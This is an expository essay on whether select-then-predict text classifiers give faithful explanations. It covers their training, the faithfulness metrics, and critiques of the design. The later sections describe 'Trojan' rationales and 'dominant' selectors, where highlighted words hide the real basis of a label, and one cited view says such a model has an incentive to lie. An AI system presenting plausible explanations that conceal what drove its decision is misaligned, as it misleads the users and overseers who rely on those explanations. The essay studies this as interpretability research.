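# Do faithful-by-construction rationales explain a model's decision?

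## How a select-then-predict model works

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text. It might label a film review as positive or negative, or the facts of a human-rights case as a violation or no violation. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn words into long lists of numbers and combine them over many layers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why one review was labeled negative and another positive. A select-then-predict model addresses this with two networks. The selector reads the whole text and picks out a few words, then the predictor receives only those words and outputs the label. The selected words, called the rationale, are given to the user as the explanation of the label.

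People want such explanations for practical reasons. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) points out that predictions in medicine can drive the choice of treatment, so somebody has to be able to check what a prediction rests on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a person who wants to dispute a decision because the model ignored something important, and a developer who needs to know whether an error came from using the wrong part of the text or from drawing a wrong conclusion from the right part. A user with no view of the case may want to know how far to trust the label, and would trust it less after learning that it rested on punctuation. Without a reliable explanation, nobody can tell whether a classifier is using something it shouldn't, such as a person's gender.

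### Explaining from outside, or building the explanation in

The more common approach, called post-hoc explanation, studies the classifier after training, without changing it. One well-known tool, LIME, feeds the classifier many altered copies of a text, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model then gives each word an importance score. Other tools compute how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. These tools are attractive because they work on almost any classifier without retraining it, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

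Dai and Goebel (2026) object in *Learn from A Rationalist* that the words a post-hoc tool scores as important may not be the ones that mattered to the prediction. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) explain one reason in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*: by the middle layers of a modern network, the numbers stored at one word's position may hold information from every other word in the text. A high score at "disappointed" can therefore reflect the whole sentence, in which case highlighting only that word is misleading.

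Select-then-predict models make the explanation a working part of the classifier. Lei and colleagues proposed the design for text in 2016, and it is still in use. Dai and Goebel apply it to film reviews and to photographs, where small square patches replace words.

### The two parts at work

Let $x$ be a text of $n$ words. The selector, written $m_s$, reads $x$ and returns a mask $h$, which is a list of $n$ ones and zeros with a one for every word to pass on. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication position by position, so $h \odot x$ is the text with every unselected word blanked out. The predictor, $m_p$, takes that as its input. The whole model is then

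$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x).$$

Jacovi and Goldberg made up a short review that serves well as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Leaving punctuation aside, it has thirteen words. The selector reads all thirteen and computes, for each, a probability that the word belongs in the rationale. It computes these probabilities from the sentence as a whole, so the same word can score high in one review and low in another. A further step turns the probabilities into a plain yes or no for each word. Say that only the ninth word gets a yes:

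$$h = (0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,0,0,0,0).$$

Multiplying $x$ by $h$ wipes out twelve words. In Dai and Goebel's version a row of zeros replaces the numbers that stood for each of them. The predictor receives "disappointed" and outputs "negative", and the user gets the label together with the review, with that one word highlighted. (The label happens to be wrong, since the reviewer liked the film and wanted more of it.)

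If the selector had passed on "Interesting" instead, the same predictor would presumably have output "positive". The selector's choice of words can therefore determine the label. Jacovi and Goldberg built their example around the suspicion that "Iran", a word the selector receives but does not pass on, determined the label in this case.

The mask $h$ records only which positions the selector chose, while the rationale is the words at those positions. A highlighted text shows both at once. Names for the selector and predictor vary between papers. Lei and colleagues call the selector the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder", but *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses "encoder" for the selector.

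### Two ways of training

The training data usually contain texts and their correct labels, with no indication of which words a good rationale would include. Lei and colleagues train both networks at once on the label alone, an arrangement known as joint training. For a text $x$ with correct label $y$, written as a number, the training procedure tries to make this cost small:

$$\lVert m_p(h \odot x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t h_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |h_t - h_{t-1}|.$$

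The first term is the predictor's error. The second counts the selected words, and without it the selector could pass on the entire text and explain nothing. The third counts the places where the mask switches between zero and one, which favours phrases over scattered words. In the film review, the last two terms add up to $2\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ for "only disappointed" and $2\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$ for "history" and "disappointed", which are not adjacent. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much length and breaks count relative to accuracy.

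Networks are usually trained by following a gradient, but a yes-or-no choice doesn't have one. Lei and colleagues therefore draw masks at random from the selector's probabilities and adjust those probabilities in favour of masks that led to a low loss. Dai and Goebel use a smoothed version of the choice and replace the length penalty with a target share of the text, 10 percent in their main experiments on film reviews. In both versions, the selector learns which words help this particular predictor, while the predictor learns from whatever this particular selector passes on. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem, because at the start neither network works well enough for the other to learn from it.

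Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, avoids the problem by training in separate stages. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it only to score the words, for instance by their attention weights. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed length. Finally, they train a new classifier, the predictor, only on these extracts. The scores need not accurately explain the first classifier's decisions, because the user never sees that classifier's labels.

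The loss in accuracy varies with the task. On long film reviews, with 30 percent of the text, the best version of FRESH reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. On single sentences from reviews, with 20 percent of the words, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full-text classifier. Jain and colleagues' own implementation of the 2016 joint method scored 0.87 and 0.74 on the same two datasets.

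### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two should be kept separate. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with an obviously poor one. They add that people cannot check faithfulness by reading the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

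Writers on select-then-predict models often use "faithful" more narrowly. Jain and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg observe in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* that the literature accepts a rationale as faithful when the selected text was provably the only input to the predictor. In this sense, an explanation is "faithful by construction" if the model's architecture forces the prediction to depend on it. Defenders of the design argue that this dependence makes the selected words a faithful explanation, however complicated the predictor is.

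Plausibility is easier to test, because researchers can ask people. They compare the model's rationales with words that human readers have marked, or show people the rationales and see how they interpret them. Jain and colleagues showed people extracts from 100 film reviews, and three people classified each extract without seeing the rest of the review. The majority verdict was right for 92 percent of the unbroken passages that FRESH selected, 99 percent of the passages that humans had marked, and 84 percent of the passages chosen at random. A high score on this test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since much of a long film review reveals whether the writer enjoyed the film.

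Rationales that score well on faithfulness tests are not necessarily plausible. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, applied two post-hoc methods to a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The extracted passages scored well on faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give. The expert comparison covered only ten cases.

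### The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) set two conditions for an ideal rationale. The rationale should predict the label as well as the full text does, and the remaining words should not contain enough information to predict it. DeYoung and colleagues turned these conditions into scores for ERASER, a shared collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages.

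Let $j$ be the label that a classifier $m$ predicts for the full text $x$, and let $m(x)_j$ be the probability it assigns to that label. Write $r$ for the rationale and $x \setminus r$ for the text with the rationale removed. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j.$$

Some invented numbers for the film review, with "disappointed" as the rationale, show how the scores behave.

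| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.80 |
| "disappointed" alone | 0.75 |
| The review without "disappointed" | 0.60 |
| Nothing (every word blanked out) | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the classifier loses little confidence when it is given only the rationale, and a high comprehensiveness score, because it loses a lot when the rationale is removed.

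Some authors reverse the first score so that higher is better. Namazov and colleagues subtract the loss from 1, which gives the same rationale a sufficiency of 0.95. They then rescale so that a blank text scores 0 and a rationale that loses nothing scores 1. Here the blank text has an unscaled score of 0.70, so the rescaled sufficiency is (0.95 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.83. The rescaled comprehensiveness is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which version each paper uses.

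A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. When DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of film reviews with LIME and averaged over several rationale lengths, sufficiency was 0.093 and comprehensiveness was 0.187. A random ranking gave 0.330 and 0.058, so LIME had clearly found words that mattered to that classifier. However, both scores require running the classifier on text with words removed, and Sun cautions that such text may differ from anything in the training data.

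"Sufficient" has two meanings in this literature. Applied to the architecture, it means that the rationale alone produces the prediction, because the predictor has no other input. This needs no measurement and holds however poor the selection is. If the selector passed on only the word "about", the label would still come from "about" alone. The sufficiency score, by contrast, compares a classifier's output on the full text with its output on the rationale, and "about" would probably score little better than a blank page. The score also requires a classifier that can handle the full text, whereas the predictor in a select-then-predict model has been trained only on extracts.

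DeYoung and colleagues reported sufficiency and comprehensiveness only for models that give every word a graded importance score. For the select-then-predict models, they instead reported agreement with human-marked passages, because they considered these models "inherently faithful". They note in a footnote that this assumes the selecting and predicting parts are independent.

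## The case that the selected text is a faithful explanation

Defenders of select-then-predict models argue that the selected text is a faithful explanation because the predictor receives only that text. Anyone can confirm what the predictor receives from the code, without understanding the predictor or running any tests.

### The exact guarantee

Take two texts $x$ and $x'$ of the same length. Suppose that the selector returns the same mask $h$ for both, and that both have the same words wherever $h$ has a one. The model then gives both texts the same label:

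$$m(x) = m_p(h \odot x) = m_p(h \odot x') = m(x').$$

The outer equalities follow from the definition of the model, with $h$ in place of $m_s(x)$ and $m_s(x')$. The middle one holds because multiplying by $h$ blanks every position at which the texts could differ. The predictor therefore receives identical inputs, and a network with fixed weights and no randomness produces the same output for both. The argument holds for a predictor of any size, but it requires the blanking to happen before any network mixes the words together. Otherwise, the numbers at a selected position could already hold information about the rest of the text.

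In the film review from the previous section, the rationale was only the ninth word, "disappointed". The label would stay "negative" even if someone replaced the other twelve words, as long as the selector still chose only that word.

The guarantee holds only if the selector keeps choosing the same words. Because the selector reads the whole review, an edit to an unselected word may change that choice. Unselected words can therefore influence the label, but only by influencing which words the selector picks.

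### How much the defenders claim

Lei and colleagues made a fairly modest claim in 2016. They wanted short rationales that would lead to nearly the same output as the full text. Their main evidence came from beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. They trained the model on these reviews, then checked whether the words it selected for a rating came from sentences about that aspect. For appearance, 96 percent did, compared with 81 percent of the words an attention-based model selected. They also used rationales to search a help forum for similar questions. About 12 percent of a question's words, chosen from its title and body together, worked slightly better than the whole body, with a retrieval score of 54.6 out of 100 compared with 53.0. These results are good evidence that the selector finds relevant text, but not of how it does so.

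Jain and colleagues go further, writing that a user can be certain that only the words in the extract contributed to the predictor's output. They limit the claim to the predictor, calling the rationale faithful "with respect to pred". They concede that their method cannot readily explain why it selected a particular extract, or how the predictor gets from the extract to the label.

Other papers that use the design omit the qualification. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls the design's advantage "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction.

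The derivation above supports Jain and colleagues' wording, but it supports the stronger wording only if "the prediction" means the predictor's step. In the full process from text to label, unselected words contribute whenever they affect the mask. Much of the dispute about these models therefore depends on whether a user who asks why a text got its label is asking about the predictor alone or both networks. The rationale answers the first question faithfully, though not in detail, but the guarantee covers only part of the answer to the second.

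Later versions of the design, such as those in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), let the developer set how much text the selector passes on, but they don't change the guarantee.

### Why post-hoc scores carry no such guarantee

A post-hoc tool explains a classifier that received every word, so a low score is only an estimate that the word didn't matter. The problem is clearest with attention weights, which many models use to scale the input from each word or sentence, because even a sentence with a small weight still reaches the predictor. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* gives an example in which the first of two sentences is more informative, but the predictor is most accurate when the second has the larger weight, because it can still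 use the first through its smaller weight. A user who took the weights as an explanation would conclude that the less informative sentence mattered more. A mask of ones and zeros prevents this, since the predictor receives nothing from a sentence that gets a zero.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the general problem to ordinary training, which does nothing to make a model compute its output in a way that matches a later explanation. They add that attribution scores often measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, which may differ from the effect of changes a person would care about. They have an interest in the argument because they built a language model designed to be interpretable, but the point about tiny changes doesn't depend on their model. In practice, post-hoc explanations also tend to disagree with one another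 even about the same text, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes. When two tools highlight different words, the user needs another test to choose between them. In a select-then-predict model, there is a definite answer to which words reached the predictor.

Some attribution methods come with a proof of a different property. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) points out that, for additive models and ensembles of decision trees, these scores provably add up to the gap in output that they are meant to explain.

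Shapley values can add up to the correct total and still give a score of zero to a word that affects the output. Suppose a decision tree outputs 0 for an empty text, +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for "not good". Adding "good" to the empty text raises the output by 2, and adding it to "not" lowers the output by 2, so the Shapley value of "good" is 0. The value of "not" is the average of 0 and −4, which is −2. The two values add up to −2, the output for "not good", but "good" has a score of zero even though deleting it would change the output from −2 to 0. In a select-then-predict model, deleting an unselected word can't change the output if the mask is held fixed.

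### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

The guarantee helps to a different degree with each of the three uses that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

Someone whose human-rights complaint a model has labeled "no violation" might object that the selected passage doesn't support that label. The model's operator can't reply that something elsewhere in the file supported it, because the predictor received nothing else from the file. The two sides can then argue about a passage both can read. The complainant might instead object that the model overlooked an important passage. If that passage is missing from the rationale, the predictor didn't receive it, and an expert can add it to the extract, run the predictor again and see whether the label changes. With a post-hoc highlight, the parties would first have to settle whether the classifier had ignored the passage, which they might never be able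 to do.

Because the extract is the model's intermediate output, a developer can use it to find which part of the model caused a wrong prediction. If a competent reader could work out the correct label from the extract, the predictor made the error. If not, the selector selected the wrong words, which requires a different fix.

Jain and colleagues ran a similar check when they gave extracts to people instead of the predictor. On the MultiRC dataset, where the task is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true, people were right 87 percent of the time from human-marked passages and 69 percent from the best unbroken FRESH extracts. The extracts had evidently left out things that people needed. However, the trained predictor reached an F1 score of 0.67 on such extracts, and a classifier given the full text, including what the extracts left out, reached only 0.68. This suggests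 that a better selector wouldn't have helped much, and Jain and colleagues found no improvement on MultiRC when they trained the selector on human-marked passages.

Advice is the hardest case, because the user doesn't know the right answer and has to decide how far to trust the model's. If the rationale consists of commas, the predictor received only commas, and the user has good reason to ignore the label. A post-hoc tool that highlighted commas might be wrong about the classifier. The guarantee is less useful when the rationale looks sensible, since people are not very good at telling a well-chosen extract from a poor one. Jain and colleagues asked readers to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. On film reviews, the average was 3.31 for unbroken FRESH passages and 3.18 for random passages. On MultiRC, it was 2.78 for FRESH and 2.85 for random passages. A user should therefore be slower to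 raise their trust after seeing a good rationale than to lower it after seeing a bad one.

### A partial explanation with a proof

An obvious objection, which Jain and colleagues concede, is that the selector remains unexplained. Defenders can best reply that nobody has a complete and reliable explanation of a neural classifier to offer instead. A post-hoc heatmap appears to cover the whole route from text to label, but it may be wrong, and the user can't tell where or by how much. A rationale covers only one step, but it shows exactly which words went into that step. The user also knows that the selection step is unexplained and can look for other ways to check it.

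A model with a hard selection easily gets stuck on a poor choice of words during training, so *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* adds a second predictor that receives the whole text through attention weights. After training, the method gives up this second predictor and keeps the one that receives only the selected words, so that the exclusion guarantee holds for the finished model.

I think the reply is a good one, but how good depends on the selector.

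A selector that always passes on the first twenty words gives every text of the same length the same mask, so the condition in the guarantee always holds, and no edit after the twentieth word can change the label. A large network that has learned from the labels which words to pick may do much of the classification in choosing them. The proof holds for both selectors but leaves far more unexplained in the second. Defenders therefore have a reason to restrict what the selector can do. FRESH restricts it by training in separate stages, and other designs do so through the architecture.

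### Scoring each sentence separately

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a model that never reads the document as a whole. It splits the document into sentences and runs the same network on each one separately, together with the claim or question at issue. For each sentence, the network produces one score per label. The sentence with the highest single score becomes the rationale, and the label with that score becomes the prediction. In symbols, with $q$ for the claim, $s_i$ for the $i$-th sentence and $z_i$ for its list of label scores,

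$$z_i = m(q, s_i), \qquad \hat{r} = \arg\max_i \, \bigl(\max z_i\bigr), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max z_{\hat{r}}.$$

One of their examples is the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. The scores below are invented.

| Text that the network receives with the claim | "Supports" | "Refutes" |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A sentence about her withdrawal from public life | 0.6 | 0.5 |
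| "Crawford married four times." | 4.1 | 0.3 |

The highest score is 4.1, so the model outputs "supports" and shows the last sentence. No sentence affects another's score, so editing the sentence about her withdrawal from public life changes only that row. The label can change only if the edited sentence scores at least 4.1, and the user then sees that sentence as the new rationale. The model therefore can't base its label on one sentence and show the user another. The row with no sentence also lets the model show that it labeled the claim without evidence.

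During training, the network makes a prediction from every sentence, and the loss weights each sentence's error by its relative score. The weights must add up to one, so the network can't lower the loss by setting every weight to zero. It has to give high scores to the sentences from which it can predict the correct label.

The restriction lowers accuracy very little on some tasks and a great deal on others. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the model was 90.1 percent accurate, while an ordinary classifier with the full document was 90.2 percent accurate. On MultiRC the figures were 66.8 and 67.7 percent, and on film reviews they were 60.6 and 90.1 percent. Reviewers usually mention both good and bad points, so you can't tell from a single sentence of praise whether the writer recommends the film. When Glockner and colleagues also trained the model on human-marked rationales,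 its accuracy on film reviews rose to 85.8 percent.

The MultiRC result is odd because every question in that dataset is meant to require at least two sentences. Glockner and colleagues found that when their model labeled an answer true, the sentence it had selected usually shared many words with the answer. They then grouped the test questions by how many of three single-sentence models had answered them correctly. An ordinary classifier given the full passage had an F1 score of 93.3 out of 100 on the questions that all three got right, and 11.8 on those that none did. Some gap is expected because hard questions are hard for most classifiers, but one this large suggests that the full-text classifier wasn't combining sentences either. That would explain why Jain and colleagues' full-text classifier gained so little from the text that the extracts left out.

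The guarantee in this model applies to whole sentences. The film review about Iran is a single sentence, so the model would highlight all of it, and the user couldn't tell whether "Iran" or "disappointed" had produced the label. The model also can't link "she" to a name in an earlier sentence. Glockner and colleagues write that they "essentially buy faithfulness" by leaving out everything else, and warn that an attacker could exploit the missing context. They recommend always showing the selected sentence within the original document, so the reader can see what the model did not use.

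## The case that the selector may already have made the decision

In most select-then-predict models, the selector reads the whole text and has learned from the labels, so it could classify the text itself. If it did, and then picked words that make the predictor output the same label, the user would see words that the predictor did use but that had little to do with why the text got its label.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe several forms this problem can take, and argue that readers expect more of a highlighted passage than the design can guarantee. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2022) construct a model that has this design but explains nothing. Both teams accept that the predictor receives only the selected words, but deny that this is enough to make those words an explanation.

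### A predictor that only counts words

Zheng and colleagues start with an ordinary classifier, $c'$, which reads the whole text and labels it positive or negative in a way nobody can explain. They then define a selector, $s'$, that selects the first word of the text if $c'$ outputs "positive" and the first two words if it outputs "negative". They train a predictor, $c$, to reproduce the label from the selected words, which it can do just by counting them.

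For the film review about Iran, the model has two possible results:

| Output of $c'$ | Words that $s'$ selects | Output of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "Interesting" | Positive |
| Negative | "Interesting movie" | Negative |

For every text of at least two words, the finished model gives the same label as $c'$:

$$c(s'(x)) = c'(x).$$

The model is therefore as accurate as a classifier that reads the full text. When the label is "negative", the user sees "Interesting movie" highlighted, but any other two words at the start of the review would have produced the same label.

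This model meets all the design's requirements. Lei and colleagues required a rationale to be short and sufficient, and they assumed that a short one is interpretable. Here the selection is never longer than two words, and it always leads to the same prediction as the full text. The guarantee from the previous section also holds, because two texts with the same mask always get the same label. The model violates only the assumption that a reader can understand a prediction from a short selection.

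The example also shows a gap in a common argument for the design. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* argues that a selector trained to help the classifier will pick words that indicate the correct class. But training rewards any selection that helps the classifier. In the counting model, adding "movie" helps the predictor a great deal, even though the word isn't evidence that the reviewer disliked the film.

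### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. They describe three kinds.

In one kind, the mask alone encodes the label. The selector might select words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for the other, or select more than half the text for one class and less than half for the other. The predictor can work out the mask because it receives a blank in place of each unselected word. The counting model is an example, since the number of selected words is a property of the mask.

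Another kind uses the selected words or characters, but according to a rule no reader would guess. Commas might stand for one class and periods for another, or the label might depend on the number of capital letters or the distance between dashes. A user who saw only commas highlighted would get no useful explanation and would probably stop trusting the label. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this distrust could be a mistake, because the selector may have made a reasonable, well-informed decision from the full text and used the commas only to pass it on.

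In the remaining kind, the selector passes on evidence for one class when it finds some, and the predictor outputs the other class by default when it receives none. In a human-rights classifier, the predictor might receive a passage about mistreatment when the label is "violation" and a passage about hearing dates when it is "no violation". This is less alarming than a code made of commas, since a careful lawyer might also conclude that there was no violation because nothing in the file pointed to one. But that conclusion depends on the whole file, so the user can't check it by reading about hearing dates.

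Whether a rationale is a Trojan depends on what its reader finds natural, so Jacovi and Goldberg don't think anyone could list all the possible codes. They also admit that the usual definition of a faithful rationale doesn't exclude any of these codes. That definition requires that the selected text provably be the predictor's only input.

### When the highlighted words look reasonable

An attentive user might notice a Trojan, because the highlighted words often look strange. Zheng and colleagues therefore give a second version of their model whose highlighted words look normal. The selector picks the three most positive words in the text if $c'$ outputs "positive", and the three most negative if it outputs "negative". It finds these words by comparing the numbers that represent each word with those for a prepared list of positive and negative words.

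For the review about Iran, the selector might pick "Interesting", "movie" and "history" in the first case and "only", "disappointed" and "short" in the second. The predictor can then rely on the ordinary meanings of these words, without any code. Both rationales look sensible to a user, but $c'$ determines which one the user sees.

Anyone who inspected the code for this version would still find a classifier inside the selector. Zheng and colleagues remove this visible classifier by distillation, training a single new network, $s$, to imitate the combined behaviour of $c'$ and $s'$. The new network reads a text and returns a mask, and a predictor then receives the selected words. The resulting model looks just like select-then-predict models trained in the usual way, and it is as hard to understand as the original classifier.

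Jacovi and Goldberg call a selector "dominant" if it chooses a label based on one part of the text, then gives the predictor a different part that leads to the same label. Their main example is the review about Iran, which the model wrongly labels negative. They suppose that "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", partly because some reviewers write "not disappointed". They also suppose that the developers trained the selector to imitate the words that people highlighted, and that people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can meet both training goals by using "Iran" to choose the label and giving the predictor "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive.

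The word "disappointed" can give the predictor as much information as "Iran" would have. For example, suppose that 200 training reviews contain both "disappointed" and "interesting", and that half of them mention Iran.

| Reviews | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Mention Iran | 90 | 10 |
| Don't mention Iran | 30 | 70 |

If the selector always passes on "disappointed", the predictor receives the same word every time. It does best by outputting "negative" for every review, which is right for 120 of the 200, or 60 percent. If the selector instead passes on "disappointed" when a review mentions Iran and "interesting" when it doesn't, 90 of the 100 reviews that reach the predictor as "disappointed" are negative, and 70 of the 100 that reach it as "interesting" are positive. The predictor can then be right for 160 of the 200, or 80 percent, without ever receiving the word "Iran".

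None of this conflicts with the guarantee, which covers only edits that leave the mask unchanged, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the mask. A complainant who disputed the label would be arguing about "disappointed", while the word that made the difference stayed hidden.

Jacovi and Goldberg write that such a model has an incentive to lie, by pretending that it made an innocent mistake about "disappointed". But the problem can arise without any intention, as long as training rewards correct labels and penalizes highlights that people wouldn't choose. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg oppose making rationales more plausible as a way to get rid of Trojans. Without the pressure to imitate people, the selector could pass on "Iran", and the user would see it. However, a limit on the rationale's length might create a similar pressure. If the evidence for a label is spread over a long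 review, the selector can't pass it all on, but it can pass on one word that leads to the same label.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other example is a long review of a book holder. The reviewer calls it nice, strong and sturdy, but also a little too expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. One hypothetical model highlights only "nice", while another highlights a wider range of remarks, as a summary would. Both output "positive". The second model's predictor can weigh good points against bad ones. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the first model's selector had clearly made a hidden decision, because it left the predictor nothing to weigh.

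The highlight doesn't quite prove that, because a selector that always picked the first word of praise or blame would also have picked "nice", without weighing anything. The longer highlight doesn't prove that the other model's selector was only summarizing, either, because that selector might have chosen its mixture of remarks to produce a positive label. In both cases, a user would have to know how the selector works to interpret the highlight.

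### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg say that "select-predict" becomes "predict-select-predict" when the selector makes a hidden decision. The final prediction still depends on the selected words, but those words depend on an earlier prediction that the user never sees. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) raises the same concern about systems where one language model writes an explanation and another uses it to answer. If the explanation steers the second model toward a particular answer, it's no longer clear "what is being explained".

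Jacovi and Goldberg think the deeper problem is that people read intentions into explanations. They cite a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. In the same way, a person who sees highlighted text will assume the model highlighted it for some purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution and distinguish it from causal attribution, which describes the steps that led to the result. An explanation can describe the steps correctly and still mislead people about what each step was for.

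They list eight claims someone might make about the highlighted words. Claims 1 to 3 treat the words as evidence for a decision, and claims 3 to 6 treat them as a summary from which a decision could follow. Claims 7 and 8 describe the failures above.

| | Claim about the highlighted words | What can go wrong, or where the claim applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They support the decision | The predictor may be using them as a code |
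| 2 | The model selected them after deciding | The design is supposed to select before it predicts |
| 3 | They are enough to make the decision | The selector may have needed other words to settle on the label |
| 4 | The model selected them without regard to the decision | A selector trained on the labels may have chosen them to produce a certain label |
| 5 | The model selected them before deciding | The selector may have decided first |
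| 6 | They include all the information behind the decision | "Iran" can matter without appearing |
| 7 | The pattern of highlighting is enough for the predictor to decide | True of the counting model |
| 8 | They explain nothing | True, in Jacovi and Goldberg's view, of a dominant selector |

No model could satisfy all of claims 1 to 6, because claim 2 contradicts claims 4 and 5. A developer could still aim for one of the two packages, but Jacovi and Goldberg object that a select-then-predict model can't guarantee either, especially if both networks learn from the labels. The selected words may not be a summary, because the selector may have chosen them based on a label, and they may not be evidence, because nothing requires them to support the label in a way that a reader would recognize.

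Their verdict is too strong in one respect. If "the decision" means only the predictor's output, the architecture guarantees claims 3, 5 and 6, since the predictor runs after the selector and receives only the text the selector passes on. The claims fail if "the decision" means the whole process from text to label. Many readers will take it that way, and some of the literature encourages them to. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), a survey, describes rationales as revealing the model's decision-making process to anyone who reads them.

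The two papers also disagree about whether the model should select words before or after it makes the decision. Zheng and colleagues want the selector to be an "unbiased evidence collector" that highlights everything relevant and leaves the decision to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer evidence for a decision the model has already made openly, and they propose labeling the full text first and selecting words afterwards.

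### What is interpretable if neither part is?

Defenders of the design accept that the predictor is a black box. Jain and colleagues present this as an advantage, because developers can use a predictor of any complexity. Zheng and colleagues ask what in the model is interpretable if the selector is a black box too.

A defender could answer that the text the selector passes on is interpretable. Zheng and colleagues address this objection with an analogy to image classifiers, which usually turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then compute the label from those numbers with a simple final layer. The embedding is a condensed version of the picture, as a rationale is of the text. It also has some meaningful structure, because similar pictures tend to have similar embeddings. Yet researchers rarely treat the embedding alone as an explanation of the label, because the network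 that produced it is a black box. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale isn't an explanation by default either, even though it consists of words.

The analogy is imperfect because "disappointed" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the network, which a number in an embedding usually lacks. People can dispute an extract or add to it, but nobody could do that with a list of several hundred numbers. Each number in an embedding can also combine information from the whole picture. A selected word contains only itself, so information about the rest of the text can reach the predictor only through the choice of words.

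However, this narrower channel can still carry a hidden decision. A selector that passes on one word from a thirteen-word review has thirteen options, and it needs only two to convey "positive" or "negative". The embedding also has one advantage in the comparison, because the final layer of an image classifier is often a weighted sum that anyone can compute, while the predictor in a rationale model is usually another large network.

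The modest answer to Zheng and colleagues' question is that the readable text between the two networks helps people check whether the label follows from the extract, but not whether the selector had already made the decision. They go too far when they claim that accepting an unexplained rationale at face value is no different from doing the same with an ordinary classifier's prediction. Someone who sees an irrelevant extract at least learns that the explanation has failed, whereas an ordinary classifier gives no such warning. But they are right that when the extract looks sensible, as it does in the disguised version of their model, the user has learned very little about how the model reached its label.

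### Whether the demand for explanation ever ends

If a rationale needs an explanation of the selector, the explanation of the selector may need explaining too. Suppose a developer adds a second selector, $m_t$, that limits what the original selector can read:

$$x_2 = m_t(x) \odot x, \qquad m(x) = m_p(m_s(x_2) \odot x_2).$$

For the film review, $m_t$ might pass "Interesting", "Iran" and "disappointed" to $m_s$, which then picks "disappointed". The user would know that the original selector had access to "Iran" but not, for instance, to "short". But $m_t$ had access to the whole review and might have made a hidden decision. Adding a third selector before $m_t$ would raise the same question about that selector.

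Other designs also leave part of the model unexplained. Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues object in *This Reads Like That* (2023) that rationales don't show how a network combines the selected words. Their alternative labels a text by comparing it with examples from the training data, but they concede that it relies on a black-box network to turn sentences into numbers. If an explanation had to cover every part of the model, no neural classifier would be explained.

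The critics don't need such a strict standard, because an unexplained selector raises a different doubt from an unexplained predictor. A user who doesn't know how the predictor got from "disappointed" to "negative" can still see that the label came from that word and judge whether it makes sense. But if the selector is unexplained, the user doesn't know whether "disappointed" had any bearing on the label before the selector chose that word. A developer could remove that doubt without explaining everything about the selector, by showing that it hadn't already determined the label when it chose the words. There are a few ways this might be possible.

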